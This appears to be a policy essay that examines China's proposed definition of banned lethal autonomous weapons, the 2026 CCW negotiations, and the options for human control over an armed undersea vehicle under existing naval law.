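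The word "all" greatly narrows the ban, which would cover only one of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no characteristics. China also wrote that the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five. If a weapon must meet every item on the list, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further, although the phrase seems to leave room for a broader one.

China says acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them "at any time", and their use must follow the basic rules of the law of war, including telling combatants from civilians and avoiding excessive harm. China wants each country to decide for itself how to regulate these weapons. It also asks for training and for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle.

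Many weapons fall between the two categories. A weapon that nobody can suspend, but that attacks only warships and never learns, meets neither the test for acceptable weapons nor the test for unacceptable ones, and China's proposal contains no rule for it.

### Is the definition too narrow?

The definition is so narrow that a ban requiring all five characteristics would not cover a simple anti-personnel landmine. A landmine can kill, nobody controls it after it is laid, nobody can stop it short of clearing it, and it explodes under a soldier or a child. It lacks only one characteristic, the ability to learn.

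Kania made a similar criticism in 2018. Under China's definition, a weapon would fall outside the proposed ban if it involves even limited human participation, can tell legitimate targets from others, or has a failsafe that shuts it down if it malfunctions. She thought such a ban might be symbolic and implicitly legitimize every other autonomous weapon. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban while its understanding of human control includes "many shades of grey".

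The Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed did not consider the definition narrow. An online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes them as saying that weapons with no human oversight could soon be a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the definition is aimed at the next generation of weapons, as the ban on blinding lasers was. States adopted that ban before anyone had used the lasers, and 111 states had joined the protocol by May 2026.

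China's argument for a narrow scope is practical. In 2022 it wrote that the technology has many civilian uses, and that broader discussions would cause more disagreement among states and make any outcome less likely. It also argued that a general ban might weaken countries' legitimate defences. Other powers' positions lend some support to this reasoning. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom rejected proposals for a ban, while 26 countries supported one. Major powers would find it much easier to accept a ban limited to weapons that none of them wants than one covering weapons they are building.

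But this is also the weakness of the argument, because a ban that requires no state to give anything up changes little. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already violate the law of war. The practical case would be stronger if a narrow proposal had persuaded the reluctant powers to negotiate, but there is no sign that it has. According to press accounts, Russia rejected negotiations of any scope at the November 2026 conference.

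China's motives are harder to judge. Kania suggested that China might want to put pressure on democratic governments, which are more sensitive to public opinion, without restraining its own forces. She also saw reason to think its stated concern for control is partly sincere, because Chinese military leaders favour centralised command and hesitate to give much freedom even to people, let alone machines.

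*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a more recent study of Chinese official, military and academic writing, identifies three main principles. One is human control under the Communist Party's leadership. Another is the strategic use of ambiguity, which lets China cooperate abroad while protecting its security interests.

### A submerged vehicle that nobody can recall

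China's 2022 and 2025 working papers do not mention undersea vehicles, torpedoes or sea mines. The 2022 paper's only example of an uncrewed system is a reconnaissance drone, which China says raises no humanitarian concern because its autonomy plays no part in killing. The reading that follows is therefore an interpretation of China's wording, not its stated position.

Suppose a large vehicle carries torpedoes and attacks anything its software classifies as an enemy submarine. It raises a mast every three days to report and receive orders, and nobody can reach it in between. The table compares this vehicle with a landmine and with a version whose software keeps learning at sea, as the naval academy's researchers proposed.

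| Characteristic | Simple landmine | Vehicle with fixed software | Vehicle that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | yes | yes | yes |
| No human control during the entire task | yes | depends on what the task is | depends on what the task is |
| No way to terminate | yes, short of clearing it | probably not | probably not |
| Kills regardless of target | yes | no | no |
| Learns beyond human expectations | no | no | possibly |
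| "Unacceptable" under the all-five test | no | no | no |

Whether a vehicle has the second characteristic depends on how long a "task" lasts. If the task is one attack, nobody intervenes between detection and the torpedo's launch, so the vehicle is fully autonomous. If the task is the whole patrol, which is the definition a navy would prefer, operators can intervene each time the vehicle makes contact through its mast, so it is not autonomous in China's sense.

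China's third characteristic, "impossibility of termination", means that "there is no way to terminate the operation" once it has started. This wording fits a weapon's design better than whether it is in contact. On that reading, lost contact alone doesn't meet the test, because a vehicle that obeys stop orders can be terminated even if the order arrives three days late. A vehicle with no receiver would meet it, and so would one whose software ignored orders after it had begun an attack. If the test were instead whether anyone can stop the vehicle at a given moment, a vehicle in contact for a few minutes every three days would have the characteristic for almost the whole patrol and lose it during each contact. That would be an odd result for a category meant to decide which weapons to ban.

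It makes more sense to judge the third characteristic by whether people can stop the weapon than by whether its operation eventually ends. Every vehicle stops when its energy runs out, so if that counted as termination, no weapon could ever have this characteristic. A timer that disables the weapons after 30 days is a halfway case, because people set it before launch but cannot change it afterwards. If a ceasefire came on the tenth day and the vehicle missed its contacts, it could still attack for another 20 days.

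The same reasoning applies to a device that neutralises a mine or torpedo after a set period. It removes a danger that would otherwise last for years, but nobody can use it to call off an attack. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the test, this makes no practical difference, because a vehicle that attacks only submarine-like sounds already lacks the fourth.

The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate killing, is easy to avoid. China describes a weapon that kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", which suggests one that makes no attempt to choose its targets. A vehicle that tries to attack only submarines but often mistakes other vessels for them would not have this characteristic, although its accuracy would still matter under the law of war.

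The fifth characteristic, evolution, is the vaguest. A reader of the online post asked how it would apply to AI that changes its behaviour by consulting stored notes, without retraining. A vehicle could do something similar by recording the sounds of ships it meets and comparing later sounds with them. China encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but not for termination, which raises the hardest question under water.

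The conditions for an acceptable weapon are much harder for a submerged vehicle to meet. People must be able to suspend the weapon "at any time". An acoustic order could reach a vehicle 50 km away in about half a minute, which might be fast enough, but a coded extremely low frequency order would take about 45 minutes. A stop order sent through the mast would take up to three days, and 36 hours on average if the need for it arose at a random moment. A delay that long does not fit any ordinary meaning of "at any time". A timer would not meet the condition either, because human beings must do the suspending.

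If China applied its own wording strictly, it would keep armed vehicles where they have a working communication link or forbid them to fire when out of contact. But the wording leaves ways around this. China tells each country to consider "the complex and open environment" when regulating acceptable weapons, and a navy could cite the sea as an example. "Human control" may also not require an operator who can intervene. If it means that the weapon follows orders from the proper chain of command, a vehicle carrying out a plan that senior officers approved before launch might count as controlled.

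China also gives reasons for autonomy that have nothing to do with poor communication. According to the 2022 paper, the main purpose of autonomy is to make weapons depend less on people and outside resources, adapt better and survive longer on the battlefield. Militaries seek these advantages by choice. If the physics of the sea left China no alternative to autonomous attack, its diplomats could have said so in Geneva, but that argument appears in neither working paper.

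### The forum and the votes

China's later official statements focus more on where states should discuss autonomous weapons than on which weapons to ban. Its *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, calls the CCW the most appropriate forum, supports decisions by consensus and expresses hope for substantive progress "as soon as possible". It repeats that states should balance military security against humanitarian concerns, and describes at length China's help with clearing landmines in more than 40 countries. The foreign ministry released a much broader white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, at the same time.

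China has been cautious about commitments elsewhere. In 2026 a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible use of military AI produced a non-binding declaration that stressed human control and clear command. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and BTW Media reports that China and the United States were among those that declined. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government fears that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit its restraint. That may explain China's refusal, though a declaration with no legal force would have done little to constrain it.

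The UN General Assembly offers another route because it can pass resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument on LAWS. China abstained, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting to continue until 2028"). The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against.

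The abstention was awkward for China, which has said since 2018 that it wants to negotiate a protocol. China may have objected to using a majority vote to pressure a body that works by consensus. It may also have wanted to avoid committing to negotiations over a definition broader than its own, or to avoid openly opposing Russia.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The main positions were already far apart when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to work on it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

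Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text weakened during the last night. The promised protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the text no longer addressed whether the instrument would be binding, but states were still to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

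The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. It told the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus, left its form open, and asked for a report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

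China is not among the countries that Løvold blames. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian reported on 21 November that China, Iran and several European and NATO states were among those that had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. The same summary reports that the American delegation said Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week.

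This is weaker evidence of Chinese support than it may seem. The summary gives no wording from China that would show whether it expressed support or willingness, or what the protocol should cover. With Russia certain to object, China could also back a protocol with little risk of having to sign one. Still, its reported position is consistent with what it had said since 2018, and China seems more likely than not to join negotiations on a narrow ban.

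Future rules may not follow China's definition, however. The conference also endorsed a set of agreed "elements" from the expert group's report of September 2026. They describe LAWS as potentially lethal weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Unlike China's list, this description does not require that a weapon be indiscriminate, impossible to stop or able to learn.

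Under that description, the vehicle with the mast would be a LAWS unless it reported a particular submarine and a person ordered the attack on it at a particular time. If an officer had approved, before launch, attacks on any submarine in an area, the vehicle would still be a LAWS because the officer had not chosen the target. The elements contain no specific ban on LAWS, so being one doesn't make a weapon illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross criticised the experts for doing little more than restate general principles of the law of war.

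Under the elements, states should limit an operation's duration, area and types of target, and ensure as far as possible that people can stop or deactivate the weapon. 日本時事新聞 also reports the rule that nobody can transfer responsibility for using a weapon to a machine. A time limit or a self-neutralising device would count for more under the elements than under China's test, because limiting the duration is one of the measures they list. The expert group works by consensus, so China must at least have let this text pass. The phrase "as far as possible" is much easier for a submarine force to accept than "at any time", since a navy can argue that nobody could have stopped a vehicle lying 300 metres down.

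## How much control a commander could keep

Whether anyone could stop a vehicle lying deep under water depends partly on what its navy arranged before it sailed. To compare the possible arrangements, suppose a navy sends an armed vehicle to wait for a week in a busy strait 60 metres deep and attack enemy submarines. The commander is ashore, 50 km away. The vehicle can detect a submarine at 5 km in good conditions and 2 km in bad ones, and about ten other vessels an hour pass within its range.

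The UUV-300, a vehicle Horowitz describes, might attempt something like this. The Chinese company Poly Technologies exhibited it in Kuala Lumpur in 2024. It is 11.5 metres long and can launch torpedoes. At 5 knots it would cover its claimed range of 450 nautical miles in less than four days, so it would have to spend much of the week resting on the seabed.

### Limits set before launch

The simplest arrangement is for the commander to limit the area, the time and the type of target, then let the vehicle act without further instructions. At launch, the commander knows the state of the war and the usual traffic in the strait, but nothing about the specific vessel the vehicle will attack. This knowledge may be a week old by the time of the attack. However, there is no communication link to fail, the vehicle makes no noise by reporting, and it passes up only targets outside its limits.

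Limiting how long a vehicle can attack on its own greatly reduces the risk of a mistake. If ten other vessels pass each hour and the software mistakes one in a thousand for an enemy submarine, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 81 per cent over a week (1,680 vessels) and 21 per cent over a day (240 vessels).

The navy could also set the torpedo never to climb above a depth of 30 metres. This would protect surface ships even if the software misidentified them, but it would also protect an enemy submarine near the surface. It would not protect a neutral submarine in deeper water.

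An area limit works only if the vehicle can track its position accurately. If its position error grows by 0.1 per cent of the distance travelled, the error would reach about 800 metres for a UUV-300 that used its whole range.

### A broadcast that arms or recalls

A one-way broadcast to the vehicle lets the commander act on newer information. An order takes about 45 minutes to send by extremely low frequency radio, and a loudspeaker on the seabed could deliver one much faster. The commander would know the current state of the war but would still learn nothing from the vehicle's sonar.

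A commander can use the same broadcast to arm a vehicle that otherwise holds fire, or to recall one that is otherwise free to fire. Only the first rule leaves the vehicle harmless if the link breaks. Both codes need the same number of bits and the same receiver, so the physics of the sea doesn't determine which rule to choose.

A third possibility is a permission that expires. Each code could allow the vehicle to attack for 12 hours, and the station would repeat it for as long as the commander wished. The vehicle could then never act on a permission more than 12 hours old, but an opponent could disarm every such vehicle within that time by destroying the transmitter.

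A broadcast costs the vehicle little secrecy, but small vehicles still lack practical receivers for extremely low frequencies.

### Surfacing for orders

If the vehicle raises a mast every 12 hours, it makes contact 14 times during the week. Each time, the commander can read its log, check what its software has been classifying as a submarine and change its orders. But a submarine it heard three hours earlier may be 54 km away by then. The commander can therefore renew permission to attack a type of target, but can seldom approve an attack on one particular vessel. If the vehicle misses a contact, the navy again has to decide whether its permission lapses or continues.

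If each contact carries a 2 per cent risk of detection, the chance of being detected at least once over 14 contacts is 25 per cent. Hourly contact over the same period would raise it to 97 per cent.

The vehicle could also come up only when it detects something. From 60 metres, at half a metre per second, the climb takes two minutes. So a vehicle that stays out of contact in a shallow strait does so largely to avoid being seen. The risk is serious because its mast would appear close to an enemy submarine and perhaps under enemy aircraft.

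### A relay or a fibre

A seabed node or float within 5 km could pass the vehicle's sonar data to the commander in about half a minute, so the commander could judge the actual contact. *The Next Leap Forward*, a paper by the US Navy lieutenant Davis, describes an American research programme, the Tactical Undersea Network Architecture, which would join buoys by fibre-optic cable, and suggests that underwater vehicles could feed their data into it. But opponents can find buoys, and the vehicle still has to make a sound to reach a buoy.

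A fibre running directly to the vehicle would avoid the noise. It can easily carry raw sonar recordings, and light takes about a quarter of a millisecond to travel through 50 km of it. A vehicle that waits in one place hardly has to drag the fibre. A person could then approve each shot with nearly as much information as a sonar operator aboard would have. The weakness is that anchors and fishing gear could cut the fibre.

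Davis proposes another arrangement, in which a crewed submarine commands the vehicles. The vehicles find and track the target, and the submarine fires. People close to the scene make the decision, but they face the danger that uncrewed vehicles were meant to spare them.

### Permission for each attack

The last option is a rule that lets the vehicle track a target but not fire until a person approves that attack. This could work over any two-way link. Over a 50 km acoustic link, a 32-byte report and the reply take about 68 seconds. If the commander needs five minutes to decide, the total is about six minutes.

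A rough model shows what this delay costs. If submarines cross the vehicle's detection circle along random straight lines, the share still in range when the answer arrives is

$$P = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{vD}{2R}\right)^2}$$

Here v is the submarine's speed, D is the delay and R is the detection range. The share is zero if the submarine travels more than 2R during the delay. The table uses a speed of 5 metres per second.

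| What the vehicle sends | Total delay | Still in range, R = 5 km | Still in range, R = 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-byte report | 6 minutes | 98% | 89% |
| 20 kilobytes of sonar data at 800 bit/s | 9 minutes | 96% | 71% |
| 20 kilobytes of sonar data at 100 bit/s | 33 minutes | 18% | none |

A vehicle that asks for permission loses few chances when the submarine is slow and the message is short, but it loses most of them when the commander insists on seeing the sonar data over a poor link. It also loses more when the submarine is faster. At 10 metres per second and a range of 2 km, only 39 per cent of such submarines would still be in range after six minutes.

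The model leaves out the torpedo's run and assumes that the link works. If the link fails four times in ten, the vehicle loses 40 per cent of its remaining chances.

| Option | What the commander knows when deciding | Age of that knowledge | If the link fails | Cost in secrecy | Missed chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before launch | the general situation, no particular target | up to 7 days | no link to fail; vehicle may fire | none | few |
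| Broadcast that arms | the general situation, nothing from the vehicle | 45 minutes or more | vehicle holds fire | almost none | all, if the code never arrives |
| Broadcast that recalls | the general situation, nothing from the vehicle | up to 7 days | vehicle may fire | almost none | few |
| Mast every 12 hours | the general situation and the vehicle's log | up to 12 hours | depends on the rule | 25% chance of detection in this example | few, if permission lasts between contacts |
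| Acoustic relay | the particular contact, with sonar data | a minute or more | depends on the rule | relay reveals the area; vehicle makes noise | few while it works |
| Fibre to the vehicle | the particular contact, with live sonar | seconds | depends on the rule | little | few, but the vehicle can hardly move |
| Permission for each attack | the particular contact, from a report | about 6 minutes | vehicle holds fire | vehicle transmits near its target | 2% to 11% from delay, more from a bad link |

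### Does poor communication force delegated attack?

A vehicle that nobody can reach has to navigate and avoid obstacles on its own, but it doesn't have to make its own decision to attack, because a navy can build it to hold fire. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of what the navy would give up by doing so.

The argument against requiring a weapon to have human permission before it fires is that the rule may weaken it too much. The weapon could be useless against a fast submarine that passes at the edge of its range. An opponent who knew about the rule could jam the link, cut the fibre or sink the float, and then sail through the strait safely. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, because a submarine that gets through may sink a ship with hundreds of people aboard.

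These are good arguments for delegating the decision in some wars, but they do not show that delegation is necessary. Poor communication makes it necessary only if the navy has already decided to attack where it has no relays, to keep the vehicle's mast down and to let no target escape. Each of those decisions may be reasonable, but an acoustic link that takes six minutes to return a yes or no does not force the navy to make any of them.

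A navy could also require approval for each attack during a crisis, then broadcast permission for the vehicle to fire within its limits once war had begun. This resembles the attack on command in Chinese naval writing, and it reserves the more permissive rule for when losing a target would matter most.

### Submarines with captains, mines without them

Supporters of delegation can point out that crewed submarines have always worked this way without being considered out of control. Davis writes that a submarine receives its commander's guidance, makes its own plan and usually has very little two-way contact. To report, it may leave its station and transmit from a safe distance.

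Crewed submarines show that a headquarters can accept weeks of silence, but not that software can take the captain's place. General orders work because the captain understands their purpose and can interpret them. If a contact behaves strangely, the captain can wait, move closer or decide that the orders no longer make sense, and is accountable for the result.

Mines are a closer precedent. The CAPTOR mine, which could release a torpedo at a submarine without human approval, stayed in the US Navy's inventory until 2001, according to Seapower. The navy started its successor, Hammerhead, in 2018. Hammerhead's onboard processor determines whether a contact is hostile before the mine releases a Mark 54 torpedo, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026). The navy ordered $21.5 million of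 components in February 2026.

If a navy may leave a Hammerhead mine in a strait, there is a good case for allowing a vehicle that does the same thing, but the two differ in important ways. The mine stays where its navy put it, so its danger area is a circle around a known point. Marine Technology Reporter (2024) gives its torpedo a range of at least six miles, which makes that circle about 290 square kilometres. A vehicle's danger area moves with it, and if it can follow a contact without orders, the people who launched it may not know where it is.

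Hammerhead also has a communications link that CAPTOR lacked. The same magazine says that remote control lets the navy legally position the mine in peacetime. Its communications module can receive updates or send back status reports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Marine Technology Reporter (2023) reports that another new American mine can receive commands by sound. These examples show designers adding ways to control a waiting weapon from afar, despite the underwater conditions that supposedly rule this out, though they don't mean that a person must approve each shot.

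### The 1907 rules

The only treaty devoted to these weapons is the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), often called Hague VIII. States wrote it after mines in the Russo-Japanese War had endangered merchant shipping. It has three technical rules:

1. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour of the moment its user loses control of it.
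2. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
3. A torpedo must become harmless after it misses its target.

The treaty also requires states to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. Once a state stops watching its anchored mines, it must announce the danger zone "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its mines.

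The *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907) covers only mines that explode on contact, and it applies only if every country in the war has joined. The Dutch government lists China, the United States and Japan as parties, but not Russia. China joined in 1917 under an earlier government. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, but that it has influenced the customary law on sea mines, which binds states whether or not they signed.

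Each rule only partly fits the waiting vehicle. The vehicle is neither anchored nor drifting, since it steers itself. The rule that a torpedo must become harmless after a miss is easy to apply to the torpedo it fires, but it is harder to say whether the vehicle itself counts as a torpedo. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, think the answer probably depends on whether its makers designed it for a single use. If it did count as one, nobody could say when a patrolling vehicle had "missed" or finished its run.

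The rule on anchored mines comes closest to permitting the mission. It lets a state leave a weapon unwatched for months if the weapon stays in place and the state eventually warns shipping. A vehicle resting on the seabed might fit the rule's intent, but a roaming one would not, and announcing a vehicle's position would defeat its purpose.

*From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, proposes extending the one-hour rule to them. A drone would have to neutralise itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight or, if it was fully autonomous, within an hour of losing contact with its headquarters. Applied strictly, this would end the mission an hour after the vehicle first lowered its mast. If the vehicle could disarm and rearm, 14 contacts would leave it armed for 14 of the week's 168 hours. The proposal would therefore effectively ban attacks more than an hour after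 the last contact. It is a suggestion for future law, and no navy has to follow it.

### Warship or weapon?

Another option is to treat the vehicle as a warship, because warships may attack in their own right. The law of the sea defines a warship as a ship under a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew" under military discipline. *From technology to law* concludes that a vehicle with nobody aboard does not meet this definition, but the US Navy's handbook accepts officers and crews who work remotely. Experts who are updating the San Remo Manual, an influential 1994 restatement of naval law, were divided, and the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports considerable opposition to counting some uncrewed craft as warships.

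A vehicle's legal status affects how much control a commander must keep over it. If the vehicle is a ship but not a warship, Nasu and Letts write, a navy can use it offensively only by launching it from a warship that keeps sufficient control over it. A vehicle that sails from a dock and stays silent for a week would have trouble meeting that condition. If the vehicle is a weapon, it has no navigation rights, and leaving it in another country's territorial sea without consent violates that country's sovereignty. Whatever the vehicle's status, waiting there for a week would not be innocent passage, because passage has to be continuous and expeditious.

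### Reviewing a new weapon

Before adopting a new weapon, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using it would break international law. China is a party and the United States is not, though the American military has its own review policy. Nasu and Letts write that this duty would cover armed autonomous vehicles if states class them as a weapon or a means or method of warfare.

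A useful review for the week in the strait would have to examine how often the software mistakes other vessels for enemy submarines in that kind of water and traffic. It would also have to settle what the vehicle does after a missed contact, since that default rule can matter more than the sonar. Approval for a day in deep water would be little evidence that the vehicle is suited to a week in a strait.

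Software that keeps learning at sea could change after the review. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that such changes may make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. The review also depends on the state's good faith, since each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

### When the ceasefire order does not arrive

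Suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire that starts at noon on the third day. With limits alone, the vehicle stays armed for another four and a half days. If it raises a mast every 12 hours, it stays armed for up to 12 hours, or up to 24 if a storm or a patrol aircraft prevents the next contact. A permission that expires after 12 hours also caps this time at 12 hours, even without contact. If the vehicle needs approval for each attack, the ceasefire order does not have to reach it, because the commander can refuse the next request.

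A silent vehicle would not acknowledge a recall, so the government could honestly announce that its forces had stopped fighting when one vehicle had not. If that vehicle then sank a submarine, the other side could not tell whether the recall had arrived late or the government had deliberately broken the ceasefire, and the commander might learn of the attack from the news.

Less dramatic changes can also make orders outdated, such as a friendly submarine having to take a new route through the vehicle's area or a neutral navy starting an evacuation there. The captain of a crewed submarine might notice that something had changed, but the vehicle would detect only what its designers had programmed it to look for.

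A timer can disarm the torpedoes on the seventh day, but a vehicle that has sunk or run out of power still lies somewhere on the seabed with explosives aboard. Under Hague VIII, states should remove their mines after a war. A row of anchored mines marked on a chart is far easier to remove than a vehicle last heard from several days earlier.

### Is control set in advance enough?

The ICRC accepts that control set in advance can sometimes be enough. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes ordinary mines, unlike China's, which requires a weapon to have five characteristics at once. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said in August 2026 that the organisation was not asking for a ban on all such weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

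The ICRC argues that because the commander does not choose the particular target, they must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if the limits are strict. The ICRC therefore wants rules that restrict the type of target, the duration and the area, and that keep such weapons away from civilians. It also wants human supervision with the ability to intervene, "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". That last phrase may permit a weapon that nobody can contact.

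In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks states to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as warships. These are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. The experts included this restriction in earlier drafts of their text but later removed it.

An enemy submarine easily meets that test, which is the best reason to think that advance limits can do more at sea than on land. Nasu and Letts note that naval warfare mainly involves attacking objects and platforms, not individuals. Some scholars argue that the targeting rules are also more lenient at sea. Zeith (2026), in *Waging warfare at sea*, reports that the ICRC, where she is a legal adviser, rejects this view. She points out that the seas are crowded, mostly with traffic unrelated to the fighting, and that naval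 commanders often decide with incomplete information.

Knowing that a target is a submarine also does not establish whose it is. Neutral submarines are military vessels too, and several navies may use the same strait. Nasu and Letts write that using such vehicles to watch shipping lanes shared by civilians and enemy warships would be unlawful if the vehicles could not direct their attacks only at legitimate targets. The published recognition tests give little reason to think they could.

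According to the ICRC's paper, most autonomous weapons now operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene. A vehicle that spends a week out of contact in a busy strait would have none of these safeguards. I think limits set before launch are not enough for that mission. They could be enough for a vehicle that stays in one spot for a day, inside an area that neutral navies have been warned to avoid, and can fire only at targets below 30 metres.
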